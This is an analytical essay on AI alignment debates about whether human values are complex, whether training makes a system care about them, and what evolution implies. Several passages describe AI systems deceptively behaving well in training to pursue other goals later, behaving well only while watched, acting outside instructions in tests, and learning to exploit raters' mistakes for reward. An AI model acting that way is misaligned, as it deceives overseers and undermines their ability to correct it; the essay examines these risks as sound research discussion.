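Another participant summed up Barnett's position as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short, and no one thinks telephones solved any part of alignment. Defenders of the program pointed out that a stranger on the phone wouldn't know the situation and would be far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a model could know everything the AI knows about the situation. These advantages make the advice better, but they don't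 give the AI a reason to follow it.

Soares wasn't sure what Barnett was claiming, but his best guess was that GPT-4's answers showed values to be easier to extract from human data than he had once thought. He replied that the hard part of specification is singling out concepts that remain good when a very powerful system optimises for them, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He doesn't think ordinary people can do this directly, so a model that matches an ordinary person's moral judgement can't do it either.

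Barnett asked for a prediction that could show which of them was right. Soares said he didn't expect the next models, if trained only on text written up to 1990, to invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what a superintelligence should do. He added that this was only a loose test of the relevant ability. He also warned against telling a superintelligence to do whatever a language model's picture of a person would want, because small errors in how that picture reasons could grow into large differences in its conclusions.

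Soares then conceded that he doesn't think value learning is all that hard if the AI can get its values indirectly, by reference to people. He puts choosing something worth optimising for at less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and says most of the rest is being able to point an AI at anything at all. On this view, alignment would still be mostly unsolved if human values were simple. He says he had usually talked about fragility because, for most audiences, it is an early step towards understanding the problem, which makes his position consistent over time.

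### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter who read the whole exchange thought the two sides were often talking about different things. Barnett and most of the people who replied to him used "human values" to mean what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI used it to mean what people would conclude after a long process of learning and moral reflection. You can find out a good deal about the first by asking GPT-4, or a random person. The second might require new moral ideas that are as hard to reach as new scientific discoveries, and the commenter thought reaching them was far beyond GPT-4.

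Many landowners in 1700 would have sincerely defended slavery. An AI that enforced their moral judgements forever would have done something terrible, even if it had learned those judgements accurately.

MIRI's texts support both readings. The complexity thesis in its 2013 list is explicitly about "idealized human preferences". But Yudkowsky's 2007 essay refers to the judgements "you would make" about a burning building, which are already in the reader's head. Barnett uses this passage to argue that nobody should now raise the standard to a perfected morality that ordinary people can't state.

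Another point in his favour is that a first powerful AI might not need idealised values. Yudkowsky himself had recommended starting with an AI that does limited tasks under human direction. Such a system would have to know what people mean by "cure cancer", including that it mustn't kill the patients, but it could leave decisions about the long-run future to humans. Yudkowsky guessed that even this might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". If ordinary judgement is enough for such tasks, GPT-4 was real progress on the part of the problem that comes first.

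The content claim is also most secure for people's present judgements, where progress has been greatest. These judgements are full of exceptions and local detail, so a full description of them is almost certainly long, yet language models reproduce many of them well. Idealised values might be simpler, as Wei Dai suspects, since reflection could remove some of the detail, but they could still be very hard to work out. The instruction "do what people would want after a thousand years of careful thought" is short, but nobody can do a thousand years of thinking on their behalf and check the result. The difficulty in that case comes from the amount of reasoning required and has little to do with the length of the description.

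### Is it harder to care about something complicated?

Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether a system cares about what humans value, and it isn't obvious how to tell. Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Developers train these models to predict text, but that doesn't settle what, if anything, motivates the trained model. Someone else answered that calling a model a predictor is mainly a reminder of what it outputs, and that we have no good reason, from what we know about current models, to think they have motives. Neither could point to a measurement that would settle the question.

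ChatGPT's behaviour gives some evidence that a model can know what a user wants and still not produce it. For about a year, one user regularly asked it for a poem that didn't rhyme, and it nearly always wrote one that did. When he asked separately, it could tell him which words rhymed. An older and much weaker model, without the later training on human ratings, wrote unrhymed verse easily. He concluded that the later training had made ChatGPT avoid something it was able to do. A critic thought ChatGPT was better at checking poems than at writing them. That doesn't easily explain why the weaker model succeeded, but under either explanation, knowing what the user wanted wasn't enough for ChatGPT to write it.

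In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares focus mostly on whether an AI would care about human values. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and that a system trained to behave well can end up with different goals. In 2026, some of the most capable models acted outside their instructions in tests. An instruction to stay within a test is short, so unless a model misread it, breaking it is evidence about the model's dispositions, but not about how long a description of human values has to be.

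Complexity could still make caring harder to bring about, as Yudkowsky says. How much harder depends on how the information gets into the preferences. Suppose first that training has to install each bit separately, and that each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong. The chance of getting all n bits right is

P = 0.999^n

P is 99.9% for a goal of one bit and about 1 in 600,000 for a goal of 13,333 bits. If value is fragile, so that many errors in those bits would be disastrous, complexity makes a hard problem nearly hopeless.

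Now suppose the AI already has the right concept and training only has to select it with a 20-bit pointer. With the same error rate, P is 98%. The values are as complex as before, but the AI's own knowledge supplies almost all of the information. Anyone who claims that complexity makes caring much harder therefore has to show that training works more like the first case. Nobody has shown this, and emergent misalignment, in which whole dispositions can shift together, looks more like the second.

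A short pointer isn't enough for optimism, though, because other goals have short pointers too. A further reply to Barnett says that the important quantity is how complex the right goal is compared with its rivals, given what the AI already knows. Let V be human values, W a rival goal that leads to equally good behaviour in training, and M the AI's knowledge of the world. If training favours simple goals in the way that an ideal reasoner favours simple hypotheses, the odds are

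P(W) / P(V) = 2^(K(V|M) − K(W|M))

Suppose human values, V, take 20 bits to point to, and a rival goal, W, which might be "whatever gets high ratings", takes 15. The odds then favour W by 2^5, or 32, to 1. If the AI learns more about the world, both pointers might get shorter, say to 12 and 7 bits. Human values are then much easier to point to, but the odds against them are still 32 to 1 because the difference is still 5 bits.

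Rival goals can also be more likely than V as a group, even if each one is less likely. The same commenter argues that an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training, because it could work out that this would help it pursue that goal later. If there were a thousand such goals at 25 bits each, and V were 20 bits, each goal would be 32 times less likely than V, but together they would be about 31 times more likely.

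These numbers are invented, and real training only roughly resembles a preference for short descriptions. The commenter thought the comparison could go either way for some goals. He also found language models encouraging, because the goal of just predicting text may be relatively easy to point to, and an AI with that goal might have no long-term plans of its own. Whether human values have a similar advantage over their rivals depends on what the training rewards and what else the system could have learned from it, and knowing K(V) wouldn't answer either question.

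## Does it follow from a simple learning process that alignment is easy?

The optimistic argument starts from the process and concludes that an AI could come to share people's values without much trouble:

1. People acquire their values through a simple process.
2. Engineers can reproduce a simple process in an AI.
3. An AI that goes through that process will acquire human-like values.
4. Therefore alignment is easy.

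The second step is weaker than it looks, because a simple process can be hard to find, and nobody has yet written down the brain's learning rule. The third step has a larger gap, because a learning procedure doesn't by itself determine what the learner ends up wanting.

Suppose a girl is born with a crude circuit that rewards sugar when she's hungry. If all her sugar comes from lollipops while her tastes are forming, she learns to like licking lollipops. If it all comes from chocolate, she learns to like chocolate. If someone triggers the circuit by electrically stimulating her taste buds, she learns to like that. One of Pope's collaborators gives these three cases in *What is the most significant way you have changed your mind*, a forum thread where Pope explained why he had become more optimistic about alignment. The learner and the drive are the same in each case, so the differences in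 what she likes come from her experience. Changing the drive also changes what a learner wants, as with Byrnes's squirrel, which learns much as people do but wants to bury nuts.

The argument therefore uses "process" in two senses. Its first step is plausible if the process is only the learning procedure, perhaps with the innate drives, but its third step is plausible only if the process also includes the right drives and the right experience. A human childhood isn't simple, so no single meaning of "process" makes both steps true.

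An optimist can repair the argument in two ways. They can argue that engineers will work out which drives and experiences matter and supply them, which is roughly the research Byrnes has called for. That research may succeed, but the repaired argument no longer shows that alignment is easy. Or they can argue that a wide range of drives and experiences lead to human-like values, so engineers needn't match the human ones closely. Pope has argued for something like this.

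### Values as a bargain

Pope starts from the fact that natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but people don't organise their lives around having as many descendants as possible. They don't aim at activating their own reward circuits (known as wireheading) either, and many would refuse an electrode that kept those circuits permanently active. Alignment researchers call it an inner alignment failure when training towards one goal produces a system with a different one. This usually counts as bad news, but Pope observes that such a failure is also the only process that has ever produced human values. He therefore thinks researchers should ask which failures lead to values that people could live with, as well as how to avoid failures.

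In Pope's account, a brain forms many circuits as it learns, and each has some influence on decisions. A woman who grew up with dogs has circuits for dealing with dogs. Those circuits would be useless in a world without dogs, so he expects them to push her away from choosing such a world, even if a superior animal replaced dogs. Her values result from the competing influences of all these circuits.

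This would explain why people want the future to keep much of the present, while a machine that maximised a single quantity would fill the universe with whatever scored highest. It would also explain how people come to value new things, since taking up sailing or having a child adds a new circuit to the bargaining, and why they avoid wireheading, since a life spent on an electrode would leave nearly every other circuit unused. Pope thinks the same bargaining accounts for the importance of childhood and for how people reason about whether to adopt a new moral view. He concludes that evolution gave people "a pretty simple value-learning and weighing mechanism" whose essentials may not be hard to copy.

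Pope's collaborator adds that such a mechanism would tolerate errors. In Pope's picture, human values are a settlement among many fairly simple parts, and moderate changes in the strength of each part do little harm. The older picture treats human values as one enormously complicated function that an AI has to get exactly right. The collaborator thinks you would get along with a version of yourself who grew up with the rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped, and that the two of you could agree to put rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another.

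A standard economic model of bargaining shows when this is right. In that model the parties agree on the split that maximises the product of their gains, each raised to the power of its bargaining strength. Suppose a person's concerns are family, friendship and dogs, with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that they divide 100 units of resources x among them:

maximise x₁^0.5 · x₂^0.3 · x₃^0.2, where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 100

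The best split is 50, 30 and 20. If an AI mistakenly swaps the strengths of friendship and dogs, it chooses 50, 20 and 30, which achieves 96% of the best possible value. A machine that maximised the plain sum 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ would put everything into family. So bargaining protects the weaker concerns and makes errors in their strengths fairly harmless. But leaving out a concern altogether can still lose all the value, as in the earlier calculation with discovery and friendship.

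Pope also uses bargaining to explain what people do with more power. When there is more to divide, he says, weaker parties typically get a smaller share but a larger amount. People are driving many species extinct, but he thinks few people would continue if they had unlimited power, because protecting wildlife would then require them to give up almost nothing. He acknowledges that this depends on how the bargaining works, and expects that getting capable AIs to respect their own weaker parts will be "challenging, but tractable."

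### What would test the account?

Pope's evidence is mainly that the account fits what we already know about people. This gives it some support, but other explanations fit the same facts. For example, evolution might have made people enjoy novelty directly, which would also lead them to want a varied future.

There are at least two rival explanations for why people avoid wireheading. A critic in the same thread says that natural selection kept whichever reward signals worked, given how our ancestors responded to them. Selection never favoured people who maximised the signals, so we shouldn't expect anyone to want to, with or without bargaining. Another possibility, based on Byrnes's picture of the brain, is that people avoid wireheading because they predict reward imperfectly. A brain that predicted perfectly how much reward each plan would bring should find a plan to seize control of its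 reward circuits very attractive.

The account may also be less simple than Pope's conclusion suggests. When someone asked him how conflicts between the circuits are resolved, he said the details are "very complex and counterintuitive" and that he had simplified them. If those details affect what people end up valuing, the weighing mechanism is complicated.

The critic mainly objects to treating human values as something the process could produce again. A gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire another, but you shouldn't expect the second to hit the first. Human values are just what evolution happened to produce, without aiming at anything. Rerunning similar pressures might produce creatures that are equally successful and behave much alike, but that would find each other's ideal worlds almost worthless. The differences could also grow over time, because people shape the surroundings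 in which the next generation learns.

Pope's collaborator answered that nobody was proposing to rerun evolution. The plan is to work out which parts of human learning produce human values, then build only those parts into an AI. This is a fair reply to the objection about evolution, but the plan depends on having the right theory, and the collaborator acknowledged that the account doesn't include a way to tell when a theory is right.

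The critic suggested running a toy model of evolution twice and checking how far the inhabitants of the first run would approve of the world the second run produced. He doubted that this would work yet, because toy creatures might not have opinions about a whole world. A test closer to Pope's theory would leave evolution out. Researchers could train many learners with the same learning rule, change a single reward or part of the training environment, and measure how much the learners' later choices differ. Guy and colleagues did this with photographs of faces. If Pope is right, learners should keep similar preferences across large changes, including in situations they never met in training. Nobody in the exchange reports such an experiment.

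Even a clear success might not be enough. The critic grants that it may be easy to build an AI that wants a varied world, but expects it to be hard to get the kinds of variety that people appreciate. Most complicated goals lead to worlds full of intricate patterns, almost all of which would mean nothing to us. He also points out that people mostly care about people. A similar process might produce an AI that cares about AIs, and then the best we could hope for is to be its pets. The "human-like values" in the third step of the optimistic argument are therefore not the same as the "values that are good for humans" that its conclusion needs.

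### One criterion and a thousand desires

Pessimists can accept that the process is simple and still conclude that alignment is hard. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes how natural selection has a very simple criterion, how many copies of a gene reach later generations, but produced many desires that don't aim at it. No one had thought of this quantity, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, until the 20th century, and people who understand it still use contraception.

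Yudkowsky says a creature that cared only about its genes would be possible in principle. It would eat because it believed that food helps it reproduce, so it wouldn't need a separate feeling of hunger. It would give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good.

Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about the distant future, so evolution gave them rewards linked closely to what they do and only loosely to how many descendants they have. For example, eating fruit in the autumn lets an animal store fat, survive the winter, mate in the spring and have young in the summer. The animal didn't have to know this, because it only had to find apples tasty and learn where they grew.

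When our ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Rebuilding their motives around one goal would have been a large redesign, and natural selection works by small changes. In Yudkowsky's words, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." He is glad it did, because he has those desires himself and would find a universe of efficient replicators dull.

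AI training often uses a simple criterion too, such as the error in predicting the next word. The essay gives a reason to doubt that a trained system will care about its criterion, or about anything else its builders could name in advance. It also describes a case where a short criterion led to values that take a long description. So someone who accepts the essay can believe that the learning process is simple, its product is complex, and alignment is hard.

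Yudkowsky and Soares develop this comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, the chapter disputes the natural idea that developers will end up with friendly AIs if they keep selecting ones that respond in a friendly way. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies*, a critical review, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the chapter as claiming that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances, and that it would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that a taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily. Before they invented Oreos, he says, what people pursued differed only slightly from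 what was good for them.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, one of the book's online supplements, says that rerunning evolution from around the jellyfish would almost certainly not lead to human values again. Even a rerun from primates would probably go differently, because biologists are still guessing at what made our ancestors kind and have likely missed at least one important cause. Most evolved animals don't share our values. Male lions, for example, routinely kill other males' cubs.

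The supplement also argues that the small size of the genome helps explain why people really care about their friends. Our ancestors did better if others took them for good friends. A few genes can't store a complete guide to deceiving people, but they can build an animal that really does become attached to its friends, and that was the simpler way to seem like a good friend. AI training adjusts billions of connection strengths directly, so it can store a huge number of separate patterns for what to say in which situation, and it depends less on the simple solution. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that this kind of training would give an AI different values from ours even if it grew up in an exact copy of our ancestors' surroundings.

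If this is right, copying a simple learning rule could leave out a limit that helped make people honest. The argument is speculative, though. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI training also favours simpler solutions to some extent, and nobody has measured whether this effect is strong enough to make real honesty more likely than a large collection of tricks.

A companion page, *Human Values Are Contingent*, guesses that sympathy began as a by-product of prediction. Early humans could predict a rival's actions by using their own brains as a model of the rival's. That may be why people wince when they see somebody else drop a rock on their own toe. An AI that works nothing like a brain has to predict people in some other way, so it might predict them perfectly without feeling any sympathy.

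### Does training resemble evolution?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that people should stop using evolution as evidence about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

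He replies that evolution selects genes that set up a learner and its rewards, but the person's own learning is what trains their values. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in its first twenty years. When the person dies, nearly everything in their brain is lost, and the mix of genes in the population shifts slightly. AI developers adjust the system itself at every step and can respond to what they see it doing, whereas natural selection can't correct a teenager who starts to enjoy the wrong thing.

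Pope also rejects the usual account of contraception and junk food, in which humans trained in one environment and now behave badly in another. In Pope's view, modern people grew up with supermarkets, not on the savanna, and learned through their reward circuits to like what supermarkets sell. Our ancestors and modern people are like two networks trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't show how one trained network behaves when its surroundings change.

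This works well against the pessimist's analogy, but it also weakens the optimist's argument. Pope describes people with much the same genes and the same learning procedure coming to want different things because they grew up in different surroundings, which is the gap in the third step.

Other critics think the pessimists chose the wrong kind of selection. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding, in which a breeder has a goal, watches the results, and decides which animals to breed from. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has considered what would happen if the smartest friendly people carefully bred their successors for friendliness and kept checking the results. He thinks this would plausibly keep working until the successors were far more capable than people today. A reader of the book's online material for that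 chapter complained that they found no answer to this argument.

Breeding can also fail. A breeder can only check the behaviour that dogs show, so selecting for dogs that look friendly may produce dogs that only look friendly. Comparing training to breeding makes it reasonable to expect more from training than evolution achieved, but a trained system might still behave well only while someone is watching.

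A bolder reply is that evolution produced what it selected for. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures success by the number of humans, which human intelligence has enormously increased. If intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we might expect to find ruins of cities built by earlier species, such as dinosaurs. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* also objects to the usual story, in which evolution made people care about sex, and contraception then broke the link between sex and children. Many people want children for their own sake, and contraception hasn't changed that.

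But we know of only one species that has built cities, and it has had reliable contraception for only a few generations. A large population also doesn't show what people are aiming at. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist doubts that people would keep their DNA if some other format suited them better. The optimist answers that engineers train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. Both can be right, because a system can do a task well in familiar conditions and still drop the original goal when a new option appears.

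A different optimistic argument is based on which goals are easy to teach. Reproductive success is a poor goal for a learner because the feedback is rare and some of it comes after death. Food, sex, love and revenge bring frequent feedback within a lifetime, so natural selection ended up with goals that a brain can learn reliably. One forum participant concluded that evolution suggests alignment should be easy. Another replied that the lesson is to keep lowering your aim until the target is easy enough. He added that evolution had millions or billions of attempts, and that a bad result in any one was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

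Pope's essay predates models that reason at length in writing before they answer. A later commenter asked whether training these models brings back something like evolution's two levels, with a lot of thinking inside each step. Another replied that training can still respond to the content of that reasoning, whereas evolution can't respond to what an animal saw during its life. The model also keeps what it has learned about people when it moves to the next problem, while a newborn has to start again.

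Evolution shows that a simple selection process can produce minds that pursue something other than what it selected for. But it gives very little evidence about how often this will happen in systems that people train differently.

### A learner with one drive missing

To judge the third step directly, we need to know how much people's values would change if something in the process changed. This isn't the same as fragility of value. Let V be a person's values and f the process that forms them out of drives P, experience D and chance N. Remove one drive d and keep everything else:

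V = f(P, D, N)

V′ = f(P − d, D, N)

The process is sensitive to d if V′ is very different from V. Value is fragile if a powerful system using a slightly wrong V′ would choose an outcome that is terrible by the standards of V. Someone could copy the human process badly and still do little harm, either because V′ turned out close to V or because the difference didn't matter much.

Which football club a boy supports depends heavily on the street he grew up in, so that part of his values is sensitive to small changes in experience. But a fan of the rival club would run the world about equally well. By contrast, people from every kind of childhood would presumably reject a future in which nobody is conscious, yet a written description of human values that left consciousness out could be worthless. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a good future needs "detailed reliable inheritance from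 human morals and metamorals." That inheritance could come through a process that tolerates small errors as well as through an exact description, so it doesn't follow that the human process is hard to copy.

Suppose a girl grows up in an ordinary family but lacks the drive that makes injuries hurt. If her values were very sensitive to this drive, she might see little wrong with hurting other people, since being hurt has never bothered her. If they weren't, she would still learn concern for others, because she would dislike seeing her friends cry and her parents would be angry when she hit someone.

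A few people are born unable to feel pain, and as children they often injure themselves badly. In 2006, the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues published a study of how twelve such people judge pain in others. When they watched videos of accidents that didn't show the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower than other people did and found the scenes less upsetting. They recognised pain in faces about as well as anyone. Those of the twelve with more emotional empathy also gave higher ratings of other people's pain, a pattern the study didn't find in the comparison group.

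The missing drive seems to have made a difference where nothing else could take its place, but hardly any where other people's faces provided the same information. This fits Pope's idea that values have several sources and can survive the loss of one. It also counts against a simple version of the theory that sympathy works by replaying one's own pain. But the group was very small, and the study measured how people judge and react to pain, which is only part of what they value.

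Other drives may matter much more. If Byrnes is right about sociopaths, changing the innate social drives removes much of what most people consider decent, but nobody can test this by raising the same child with different drives.

These cases suggest that sensitivity varies greatly from one drive to another, and that the length of a drive's description doesn't predict it. A drive that takes ten lines of code could matter more than a hundred others together. The people in these cases also had nearly all the usual drives and a human upbringing. An AI might lack hunger, pain, fatigue, parents and a body, so the fact that someone who lacks only pain still feels sympathy is weak evidence that such an AI would.

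### A one-in-ten chance

An AI might not need to go through the human process to become aligned. In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whether AI might turn out aligned if companies kept using bigger networks and more data, and put the chance at about 10%.

He accepts that human values are a messy product of evolution. Trees are too, but he argues that very different learners would still arrive at the concept of a tree, because it sums up a lot of useful information about trees. A system that learned to predict the world might likewise arrive at a concept of what people value. Further training on people's feedback could then connect the system's goals to that concept.

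The weak step, which the essay itself identifies, is the assumption that the feedback will select the right concept. People make mistakes when they judge an AI's behaviour, some of them systematic. A system that learns to predict the systematic mistakes can get better ratings by exploiting them than by doing what people value.

The forum participant who guessed that human values need fewer than 1,000 innate parts still thinks alignment is hard, for a similar reason. Almost any complicated long-term reward will make a system more competent, because competence helps with nearly every goal, but hardly any reward will make it care about people. Even when a reward comes close, the process that assigns it is probably at least as simple as what it was meant to reward, so the system may learn to aim for the reward instead.
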